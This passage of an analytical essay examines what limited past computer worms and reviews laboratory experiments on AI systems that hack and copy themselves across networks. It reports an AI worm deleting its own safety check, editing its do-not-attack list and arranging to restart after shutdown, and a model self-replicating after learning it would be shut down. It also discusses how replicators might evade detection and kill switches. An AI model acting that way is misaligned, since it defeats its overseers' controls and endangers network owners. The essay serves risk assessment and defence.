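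The estimated cost per machine is lower for larger outbreaks. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. The Lloyd's scenarios, with roughly 30 to 73 million infected machines, imply about $2,700 per machine. Johansmeyer's chosen figure for ILOVEYOU, $15 billion before inflation, works out to $300 per machine. These worms did different kinds of harm, so scale explains only part of the difference.

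A very large outbreak could also make each loss worse. When NotPetya stopped one shipping company, customers could use another. If a worm stopped most shipping companies at once, customers would have no alternative, and all the victims would need the same repair specialists in the same week.

Lloyd's imagined a worm that arrives by email, encrypts files and forwards itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It infects 250,000 companies in the mildest scenario and 613,000 in the worst. Clean-up accounts for less than a tenth of the losses in each scenario, and most of the rest is lost business. Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect about 15 percent of the machines in a typical affected company and treated 40 percent as roughly the upper limit. That limit may be too low, because NotPetya infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank.

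In the worst scenario, the worm also deletes backups, but the loss per infected company is about $315,000, almost the same as in the middle scenario, where backups survive. The total loss is higher only because the worm infects more companies. Either Lloyd's expected companies to recover about as well without those backups, or its model was too crude to include the difference. The scenarios are therefore a poor guide to how much damage a more destructive aim would add.

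Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm in 2017 could have caused around $100 billion in damage in the worst case. That is 100 times their estimate for WannaCry and ten times that for NotPetya, but about an eighth of one percent of the world's yearly output. For a comparable worm today, they use a range of $10 to $150 billion. Security software has improved since 2017 and can now flag a machine that suddenly starts scanning its network, even if the worm is new.

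### How a patch and a kill switch work together

Worst cases like these change several things at once, and the effect of one change can depend on another. The invented worm from the growth equation shows how. It has a million possible targets and doubles every 21 minutes, or every 42 minutes if owners have patched half the machines beforehand. Suppose a researcher finds a kill switch ten hours after the release. The table gives the total number of infected machines after a day:

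| | Nobody patched | Half patched |
|---|---|---|
| No kill switch | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Kill switch used at hour ten | 998,000 | 21,000 |

If nobody has patched, the kill switch saves only 2,000 machines, because the worm has already infected nearly all of them. If half the machines have the patch, the kill switch saves 479,000, because the patch slows the worm enough for the researcher to find the kill switch in time. The patch alone halves the number of infections, but with the kill switch it cuts them by a factor of almost 50.

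One outbreak was limited by both a patch and a kill switch. By the usual test of removing one factor at a time, both were decisive, since there would have been 24 times as many infections without the kill switch and 48 times as many without the patch. Their separate effects add up to about 1,456,000 prevented infections, although together they prevented only 979,000.

WannaCry was probably similar. Without the March patch, the worm would have spread faster, and registering the domain after seven hours would have saved a smaller share of the machines. In an outbreak as fast as Slammer, a kill switch would have had to work within minutes to prevent many infections.

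### Whether victims can undo the damage

None of the five factors explains why ILOVEYOU could corrupt files on a huge number of machines without lasting consequences. Johansmeyer argues in War on the Rocks that people can reverse most digital damage, whereas damage from natural disasters is much harder to undo. In a later article there, he gives the example of Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, many of them hard to reach.

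Johansmeyer's *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* draws the same contrast by comparing a missile strike on a Ukrainian wind farm with the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The pipeline was running again after five days, and according to Small Wars Journal the insured loss was only about $10 million.

Colonial Pipeline was a single victim, though, and could get help from people whose systems still worked. Recovery also takes money, and Lawfare points out that companies can reverse damage most easily when an insurer or somebody else pays for repairs. After a very large outbreak, money and specialists could run short.

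*The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2003) defined an internet catastrophe as an outbreak that destroys data on a significant percentage of all connected computers. NotPetya may have come close to this within Ukraine, where an official said it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. Ukraine's economy kept working, and the finance minister put the loss at 0.5 percent of GDP. Neither figure is reliable, but they suggest that a country can withstand damage on this scale, at least when most of its computers and the rest of the world still function.

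Recovery helps explain why even the costly outbreaks did no lasting harm, but not why some did far more damage than others. For most of the worms in the table, it was hardly tested. Code Red and Slammer, for example, destroyed no data. When a worm did destroy data, recovery could come close to failing, as it did at Maersk.

### Speed, intensity and control

Another explanation, which Maschmeyer argues for in *The Subversive Trilemma*, is that attackers have to trade off how quickly they can prepare an operation, how intense its effects are, and how well they control it. Hurried attackers make more mistakes. Attackers who break into more systems are more likely to get caught early. Those who want precise control need longer to prepare and usually have to limit the number of targets.

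Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers spent 19 months preparing to cut off electricity in 2015, and engineers restored it within six hours. A more ambitious attack on Kyiv's grid in 2016 took 31 months to prepare. It partly failed because the hackers had entered network addresses in the wrong order, and power was back in 75 minutes. NotPetya took only six months and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but it also spread to Russian companies and led to American sanctions. Later in 2017, the same hackers released BadRabbit, which also encrypted disks but had more controls on its spread. It reached few targets and achieved little.

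Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in judging such operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. They disagree about how useful cyberattacks are to a state, but a worm can do great damage even if it is useless to its creator. The Morris worm and NotPetya did more harm because their creators lost control of them.

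The trade-off between speed, intensity and control can limit damage only if the attacker cares about control. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can give up control and have both speed and intensity. The trade-off may be one reason states have released so few destructive worms and have tried to aim the ones they did release.

Witty also fits the theory badly. Its author had at most 11 days between the discovery of the flaw and the worm's release, but it still spread quickly and destroyed data as intended. It stayed small because few people used the software it attacked.

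### Worms that left no record

All of this evidence comes from worms that somebody released and that spread far enough to be studied. Other worms are missing for several reasons, and the gaps affect the evidence for each factor differently.

Most new worms and viruses die out without infecting many computers, according to Zou and colleagues, who credit human countermeasures. In their model, if a typical infected machine needs ten hours to find a victim and its owner cleans it after five, the worm dies out before spreading widely. Patching can prevent an outbreak without anyone noticing, so the table probably understates the importance of defense. It also understates the importance of errors, because a worm whose spreading code fails never causes an outbreak to study.

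Other worms did less damage. Johansmeyer found it hard to include events below the $800 million threshold because they get little public attention. The dataset omits even Witty, one of the few worms built to destroy data.

The table leaves out worms that somebody could have released but did not. The NSA had EternalBlue before it leaked and apparently used it for spying. Other governments and criminals may have held back for fear of the consequences. Nobody can count these decisions, but they would make attackers' aims even more important than the table shows.

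The missing cases all increase the importance of aims, defense and errors, so they do not show which of the three matters most overall. The table's ranking applies only to worms that got loose and spread widely.

Missing cases also affect the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely because none has happened. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* recommends invoking the idea cautiously, if at all, after 25 years without a single catastrophic cyberattack. But 25 years is a short record for a rare event. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent, the chance of having none in 25 years would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. Even at 11 percent a year, it would be about 5 percent. The record therefore makes a high yearly risk unlikely but fits a moderate one. Also, few of the people able to build a major worm during that period seem to have wanted to do as much damage as possible.

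## AI-driven worms in the laboratory

Every worm in the historical record spread by methods a person had written in advance. Since 2024, several research groups have tested AI systems that work out on their own how to copy themselves to another machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the most complete of these experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm planned each attack with a language model and spread through most of an isolated network within a week. Other groups tested parts of the process, such as moving a large model to a new machine or running one on cheap hardware.

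### A worm that plans its own attacks

The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. They did not name the model or train it further. It dates from 2025 and fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

Small models had done poorly in earlier tests of hacking ability. Guan and colleagues thought these models reasoned well enough but lacked technical knowledge, so they built software that supplies the model with relevant information, records what it has tried and makes it drop attacks that keep failing. The paper omits many details of this software so that others cannot easily rebuild the worm.

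The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices such as cameras. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya had used. Others were configuration mistakes, such as a default password.

Each run began with one copy of the worm on one machine. It had no information about the other machines and had seven days to spread without human help. Over 15 runs, the worm on average correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The paper reports that the worm controlled 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure matches the share of identified weaknesses that the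 worm exploited.

The worm found the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent. Two-thirds of the failures to exploit a known weakness came from faulty attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark, rather than a bad choice of attack. Repeated attempts made up for these failures. When one copy failed to take over a machine, another could try later, and the copies shared stolen passwords.

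### How this differs from a fixed exploit

WannaCry tried the same exploit on every machine it reached, and it failed on those that had the patch. The Guan worm examines a machine, identifies possible vulnerabilities and tries an attack. If the attack fails, its model uses the result to choose the next one.

Earlier worms could carry several attacks (the Morris worm had four), but their programmers had to foresee each one, which is hard when a mistake exists at only one company. The Guan worm exploited such mistakes about as successfully as published flaws. With each machine weighted equally, it succeeded in 55 percent of attempts against general weaknesses and 52 percent against published flaws.

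In the growth equation, this method raises N and lowers r. The vulnerable population includes every machine with a weakness the model can exploit, so patching one flaw protects only the machines that have no other exploitable flaw. But each attack takes hundreds of queries to the model, so an infected machine tries far fewer targets per hour than a machine infected with WannaCry did.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers let it look up published information while it ran, so it did not discover the flaws itself or have to work out the attacks unaided. For two of the flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough.

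The result therefore concerns how quickly a worm can adopt an attack that somebody else has published. Guan and colleagues say this could happen within hours of disclosure. Human attackers can already be that fast, since they were exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours. But a worm already in circulation could add the new attack without its author writing and releasing another version.

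### Days instead of minutes

The Guan worm took about five days to reach half the network, or 17 machines. Slammer reached most of its targets in ten minutes, and Witty in about 45 minutes. Even WannaCry, whose infections doubled every 1.2 hours, would have spread from one machine to 17 in about five hours, roughly 25 times as fast as the Guan worm.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the model. On the project's website, Guan and colleagues accept that this gives defenders more time to detect the worm and respond, but expect the delay to shrink as chips and models become more efficient.

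The number of infected machines also grew at a roughly steady rate at first, instead of doubling repeatedly. The test set-up may explain this. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, which all 15 runs shared, and the infected machines sent their queries to this pool. Each run could make about ten queries at once, however many copies were active, because new copies added no computing power.

The experiment may understate how fast a real worm would spread later on, because a real worm's computing power could grow as it captured more GPUs. It may also overstate how fast the worm would spread at first. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm starting with one GPU could have been slower than theirs, because its copies would have had to wait for each other.

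Because the GPUs were shared, the main runs also never tested whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. The researchers tested that step separately on the five machines they had designated as having GPUs, and gave the worm administrator access from the start. It got the model running and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. When the copy could instead rely on a model running elsewhere, the worm succeeded in 30 of 32.

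### What the test network lacked

The network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine. In a real company, the worm would have had to find the weak machines among well-maintained ones, and many would have been out of reach. Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case in this respect and say that even basic separation between its parts would have limited the worm substantially. NotPetya did relatively little damage to WPP because the company's network was separated in this way.

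The experiment measured whether a small model could find and exploit realistic weaknesses once it had reached them, so the average of 20.4 machines out of 33 does not estimate how much of a real company's network such a worm would infect.

The researchers deliberately made the worm easy to detect. It did not hide its activity, and it left recognisable traces, such as the same stolen password appearing on machine after machine. Guan and colleagues argue that a hostile author could have the model plan how to avoid detection as well as how to attack. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and avoiding detection would probably slow the worm further.

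The worm sometimes changed its code without being instructed to. The researchers had given it a list of addresses not to attack, and several times it removed the address it was targeting from the list. It also deleted a safety check that was stopping new copies from starting on some machines. In two runs it arranged for a copy to restart automatically if somebody shut it down. The worm never left the test network, because the researchers enforced its containment from outside the virtual machines, where it could not change the barriers. Such a worm might remove a kill switch placed in its own code.

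In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found them, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. The researchers left this run out of the averages.

### Copying the model too

A worm that does not rely on a model hosted elsewhere has to copy its own model to each new machine and run it there. This was difficult for earlier systems. RepliBench, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, split replication into separate tasks, and none of the seven leading models tested could yet do all of them.

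Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole copying process. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two open-weight models made working copies of themselves, Meta's in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, of which 11 succeeded at least once. The smallest model that succeeded had about 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and could run on a personal computer.

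The Fudan systems already had access to their target, so they did not have to break in. The target was a sealed-off compartment on the same physical server, so the model's files never crossed a real network. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the first paper, objected to gaps in that paper's statistics and pointed out that the models had copied themselves only to another file system, but it accepted that they had copied themselves. The second study covered many more models but kept to ten trials for each. Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion, but the 10 percent figure represents a single success.

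In some further trials, a Fudan system copied itself without explicit instruction after learning, during an unrelated task, that somebody intended to shut it down. In the other Fudan trials, the researchers told the models to copy themselves, as did Guan's team and later groups. The experiments therefore mainly measure what models can do when somebody wants them to spread, and provide much less evidence about whether they would try unprompted.

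Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added the break-in. They work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They told each model to attack a particular web server, find login details on it and install a working copy of a model there. The server had a single flaw that was easy to exploit. These are the results for seven of the ten models, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

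| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

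The best-known result is the rise in success rate from 6 percent for a Claude model released in May 2025 to 81 percent for one released in February 2026. The Claude models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because they could not access their own parameters, which are on Anthropic's servers. The highest success rate for a model that copied itself was 33 percent.

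Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4 because it was better at transferring a large model and getting it running, not because it was better at hacking. Any administrator of AI systems has to do the same work. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but moved the model's files across in only eight. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36.

Refusals greatly affect the rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it copied itself in only 7 percent of all runs. But its refusals depended partly on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. The higher rates are therefore probably the better guide to what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

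Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies spread to Finland and then India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy ran its own model on the machine it had captured, which the Guan worm did not do in its main runs.

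It was much faster than the Guan worm partly because the researchers had given each machine a suitable GPU, one easy flaw and a setting that pointed to the next target, so it did not have to search for them. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third. At 9 percent, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one successor. At up to an hour each, 11 attempts would take less than half a day, but only if the copy could find 11 suitable servers.

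### What outside experts objected to

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were weakly defended and unmonitored, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed to the size of the models and the suspicious traffic that moving them would cause. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, thought the new element was the rate of improvement over 12 months.

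Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The servers also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers say the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, but they did not test this.

They reply that their main contribution is what happens after the break-in, and that other research shows hacking ability improving independently. They also say that large transfers of model files are routine where people work with AI, and that defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for, because the models they tested used several methods to move the files.

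The second reply works best for AI companies and research centres, where a new model on a server would attract little attention. It is weaker for an ordinary business, where an unexpected transfer of more than 100 gigabytes would stand out. The rate of improvement doesn't answer O'Reilly's objection, because every test in the series used the same undefended server.

### Large files and scarce chips

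Slammer fit into a single packet, whereas Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying the model takes at least 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, a speed common between data centres. It takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second, and about 13 hours at 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a small office.

A worm can get around this by using a smaller model or by downloading the files from a public site. Some of the models in the Palisade tests downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, without any suggestion from the researchers. Downloading spares the infected machine a long upload, but the new machine still has to receive and store the files.

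Another way is to spread without copying the model to every machine. In the Guan design, a machine without a GPU receives only the worm's program and sends its queries to an infected machine that has one. This lets the worm spread to cameras and office computers, but the copies on those devices are useless if defenders disconnect every GPU the worm has captured.

*Personality self-replicators* describes AI agents that have even less to copy, because they consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files and rely on a model that somebody else runs. Such an agent could copy itself almost instantly but would need continued access to the model. Guan and colleagues also mention earlier work on a worm that spreads purely as text, through instructions that AI email assistants pass to each other.

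GPUs large enough to run these models are much rarer than ordinary computers. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA, the leading maker, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for their worm's model. They base this on revenue of $472 billion and prices of about $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, but those figures give 12 to 19 million, and only if all the revenue came from GPUs. By comparison, around 400 million computers ran the versions of Windows that WannaCry could attack. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, though they expect it to grow.

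### Cheap connected devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether a replicator needs data-centre chips. They looked at connected devices such as smart ovens and TV streaming boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested.

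The devices are slow at running language models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes how the Anthropic team linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If an attack took 300 queries with answers of 500 tokens each, an invented but modest assumption, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days to attack one machine. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

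Researchers tested whether AI models could spread across eight simulated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger model from China, reached all eight in four of five trials. But each device had an open maintenance port that required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. The researchers regard the results as an upper bound.

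Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The models small enough for cheap devices therefore could not yet complete the process, and GLM-5.2, which could, is too large for those devices. Saxton reports that the researchers say they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. A small model that did so would still have to get into password-protected devices, and it would produce only about 20 words a minute if it ran as slowly as the model on the 15 television boxes.

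## Which limits a capable AI replicator would remove

The laboratory systems spread only under easy conditions, so nobody knows from experience how a capable AI replicator would fare on the open internet. The five factors that limited past worms would affect it in different ways, and much depends on who chooses its goals.

A person could release a replicator for a purpose such as theft and leave it to work out the steps. Or the replicator could act on goals nobody intended, because its training went wrong or it departed from its instructions after release. The two cases can overlap. People told the Guan worm to spread, but it also tampered with its list of machines not to attack.

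### Why powerful exploits are scarce

Most people who would release a destructive worm have probably been unable to build one. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is getting an elite exploit like EternalBlue, which both WannaCry and NotPetya used. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit. The payload is easier to obtain, since ransomware comparable to WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000.

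Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and the highest offer at one broker has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. These prices suggest that few of the world's tens of thousands of professional hackers can write such exploits, since the extra supply would otherwise soon bring prices down. Known cases are also rare. Halstead and Righetti count about four elite exploits that attackers used between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. However, an AI model sorted these cases, and no outside reviewer has checked the results. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and attackers can use an exploit for years before anyone notices.

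The rest of a worm takes skill as well. Halstead and Righetti guess that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months without the exploit. They estimated how likely different attackers are to want a data-damaging worm and to be able to make one:

| Type of attacker | Willing to release it | Able to develop an elite exploit | Able to build the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 0% | 1% |
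| Individual professional | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 95% | 100% |

The first column of figures gives the chance that, in a given year, at least one attacker of that type would release such a worm if able to. The other two columns give figures for a year of effort.

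The most willing attackers are the least able. This is partly because the world has perhaps a million hobbyist hackers but only a few dozen states with strong hacking teams. The low estimates of larger groups' willingness are also open to dispute. When Halstead and Righetti asked others, the median security expert put the willingness of ten-person teams at 60 percent, and the median forecaster at 90 percent.

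If AI gave everyone elite exploits, the yearly chance of an attack by an individual professional would rise from under 0.1 percent to about 7 percent (0.85 × 0.08), based on the table's figures and the model's assumption that all attackers of one type are equally able. Building the rest of the worm would then be the main obstacle. But Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI able to write elite exploits could probably help with the rest too, in which case the chance could be far higher.

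### A survey on AI and worm damage

In a survey, Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to compare two versions of 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving. In the other, a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

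In the second version, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in risk as three- to fivefold. Their own model, which multiplies ability, willingness and damage, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone.

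These results come from a small number of people. Of the 33 invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered the first round in mid-2025, and only 4 experts answered the second, which produced the 60 percent figure for ten-person teams. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study. Every respondent read a 16-page summary of the researchers' argument before answering, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be.

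The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look conservative, because Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos was much better at writing exploits.

The survey is a poor guide to the risk from AI replicators because it covered only worms whose code stays fixed after release. A replicator may not need an elite exploit. The Guan worm spread through default passwords and published flaws, each of which would have been useless against most machines. Halstead and Righetti say worms that adapt after release could become a serious threat at a lower level of AI ability, but they did not study them. Tailored attacks are slower, however. They took the Guan worm days, while an elite exploit can spread a worm in hours.

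### Aims

Worm writers' aims were decisive in limiting the damage of most past outbreaks, and AI will not necessarily change what attackers want. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the British government's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile groups, but highly likely to make those groups faster and more efficient. If so, AI would weaken this limit mainly by giving more people the means to act on goals they already have.

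Many of the reasons for restraint that Halstead and Righetti list apply only to people and governments, so they would not restrain a replicator acting on its own goals. Software cannot be imprisoned, and it has no home country whose police might stop tolerating its attacks and no allies whose computers it might hit by accident. Criminals also avoid worms because bargaining with thousands of victims takes too much work, but a replicator could assign a copy to each victim.

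The threat of deletion would probably do more to make an AI replicator hide than to limit the damage it does, so it may not replace the threat of arrest. A replicator with the goal of continuing to run would have a reason to avoid attention, as Conficker's creators may have done. But losing one copy matters little to a system with thousands of others, and a system that predicts people will delete it anyway gains nothing by causing less damage.

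The best reason to expect restraint from an AI replicator is that it needs working machines. The Witty worm could destroy its hosts because it had already spread by the time most of them failed, and it had nothing further to do. A replicator with a lasting goal would lose computing power with every machine it wiped. It would also depend on electricity and network connections.

A replicator's need for working machines protects some machines better than others. A replicator built like the Guan worm, which runs its model only on machines with a suitable GPU, could wipe an office's ordinary computers and lose little, as long as its GPU machines elsewhere kept working. If its goal were short-lived or purely destructive, it might accept losing every machine it runs on.

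Copies might also start to differ. Those that spread well and escaped notice would then outnumber the rest, whatever goal the first copy had. That would favor quiet copies over destructive ones, but probably only after many generations, and the longest chain in the Guan experiment had seven. Quiet copies could still steal money and secrets, and they would already be running if their goals changed.

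Modest aims are the least dependable of the past limits. If people direct the replicator, its aims depend on who those people are and whether it obeys them. If it has its own goals, past outbreaks offer no evidence about whether they would be modest, and the laboratory trials offer little.

### Errors

Past worms could not fix their own flaws. WannaCry's developers could not remove the kill switch from copies already running, and Code Red needed a new release to correct the seed of its random number generator. An AI replicator could notice a failure, find the fault and repair it while running.

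The Guan worm already made up for many of its failures by trying again. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark puts the worm's success rate at about 37 percent for a complete attack, from finding a weakness to starting a new copy. If three attempts on the same machine were independent, at least one would succeed 75 percent of the time. But the attempts are not fully independent, because every copy runs the same model and tends to have the same gaps in its knowledge.

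Some errors, such as the one in Morris's rule for limiting copies, appear only once a worm is widespread. A replicator could test its code on captured computers, but it could not test a release on the whole internet. It might misjudge how quickly defenders would react or how much traffic its copies would cause, and its first attempt could fail or expose it. A person who released it could learn from that attempt and try again, as somebody did with Code Red a week after its first release.

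Self-repair can also remove limits that people wanted, such as the safety check that the Guan worm deleted. Mistakes have sometimes increased the damage, as with the Morris worm, so a replicator that made fewer of them might occasionally do less harm.

AI would probably weaken this limit more than most of the others. A program can detect a faulty line of code because the attack visibly fails, but a mistaken belief about how an outbreak will develop does not become apparent until it is too late to correct.

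### Luck

WannaCry's kill switch worked on every copy that could reach the domain because every copy made the same check. If copies of a replicator wrote their own attack code, a weakness in one copy might not exist in another. Guan and colleagues add that their design has no central computer that defenders could shut down to stop the spread.

The copies would still all depend on the same model, or one of a few, and probably on the same software around it. If some text reliably confused that model or made it refuse to continue, defenders could place that text on many servers. If the model were open-weight, defenders could download it and search for such text themselves. The replicator could respond by switching models, but only to another that fits on the hardware it has captured.

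Losing luck as a limit would matter less than losing the others, because luck was decisive in only one of the eight outbreaks. Luck would also still help with recovery. Maersk's last domain controller survived because a power cut had shut it off, and even a very capable replicator cannot wipe a machine in that state.

### Patches and the time to install them

Patching one flaw does less to stop a replicator that can look for others. Suppose a machine has three flaws and a replicator has an even chance of exploiting each one. Patching one flaw lowers the chance of a break-in from 88 to 75 percent. The same patch would fully block a worm that carries an exploit only for that flaw.

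Attackers also use new flaws faster than most owners install patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study in which specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, defenders now sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. The security company Darktrace saw automated attacks on a flaw called React2Shell within days, and attackers compromised one vulnerable cloud machine less than two minutes after its owner put it online.

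| What people measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a flaw into an exploit, average in 2017 | About 3 weeks | *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* |
| Large-scale attacks on React2Shell after disclosure | Days | Darktrace |
| Half of users installing a patch, 2008 to 2014 | About 100 days | Halstead and Righetti |
| 90 percent of Windows 10 patches installed, 2020 | 1 week | Halstead and Righetti |
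| 80 to 90 percent of Windows patches installed, 2021 | 1 month | Halstead and Righetti |
| Fixing serious flaws found in security tests, median in 2025 | 37 days | Halstead and Righetti |

The last figure was 112 days in 2017, so defenders have become faster, but they would still need to be several times faster to keep up with attackers who need only days. In some cases there is no patch to install. Jones (2026) says attacks often begin before a flaw has a public identifier or an official warning. Jones works for Darktrace, which has an interest in stressing this because it sells software that detects attacks without relying on such warnings.

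AI also helps defenders write patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws planted by the organisers in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent. An attacker with the same system could still have exploited the 16 percent that it found but did not patch, at least for a time.

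By autumn 2026, such work had become routine. NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. But attackers, or a replicator like the Guan worm, can learn from each fix where the old flaw was, and machines without the fix stay exposed.

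### Whether good security practice would be enough

In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined software written for security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new. The AI agents searched more thoroughly than human attackers and could find a forgotten key in minutes, but their activity was so conspicuous that defenders could easily detect it. NCSC warned that later tools might be harder to detect.

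A week later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that makes the finding less reassuring. In April, it had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. For the new test, it built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

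The two findings are consistent because they concern different attackers. NCSC described what people were doing with tools anyone could get, while AISI tested two of the strongest models in existence with their safeguards switched off. AISI tested whether these models could break in, not whether they could spread, and a replicator could not simply copy either one because their parameters are on OpenAI's servers. Good practice therefore seems to work against the attackers of 2026, but AISI's test gives little reason to expect it to keep working once models as capable as GPT-6 are open-weight or somebody steals one.

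The NCSC drew a similar conclusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency asked organisations to revisit their risk assessments. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Few organisations currently come close to doing this.

### Barriers that work against many kinds of attack

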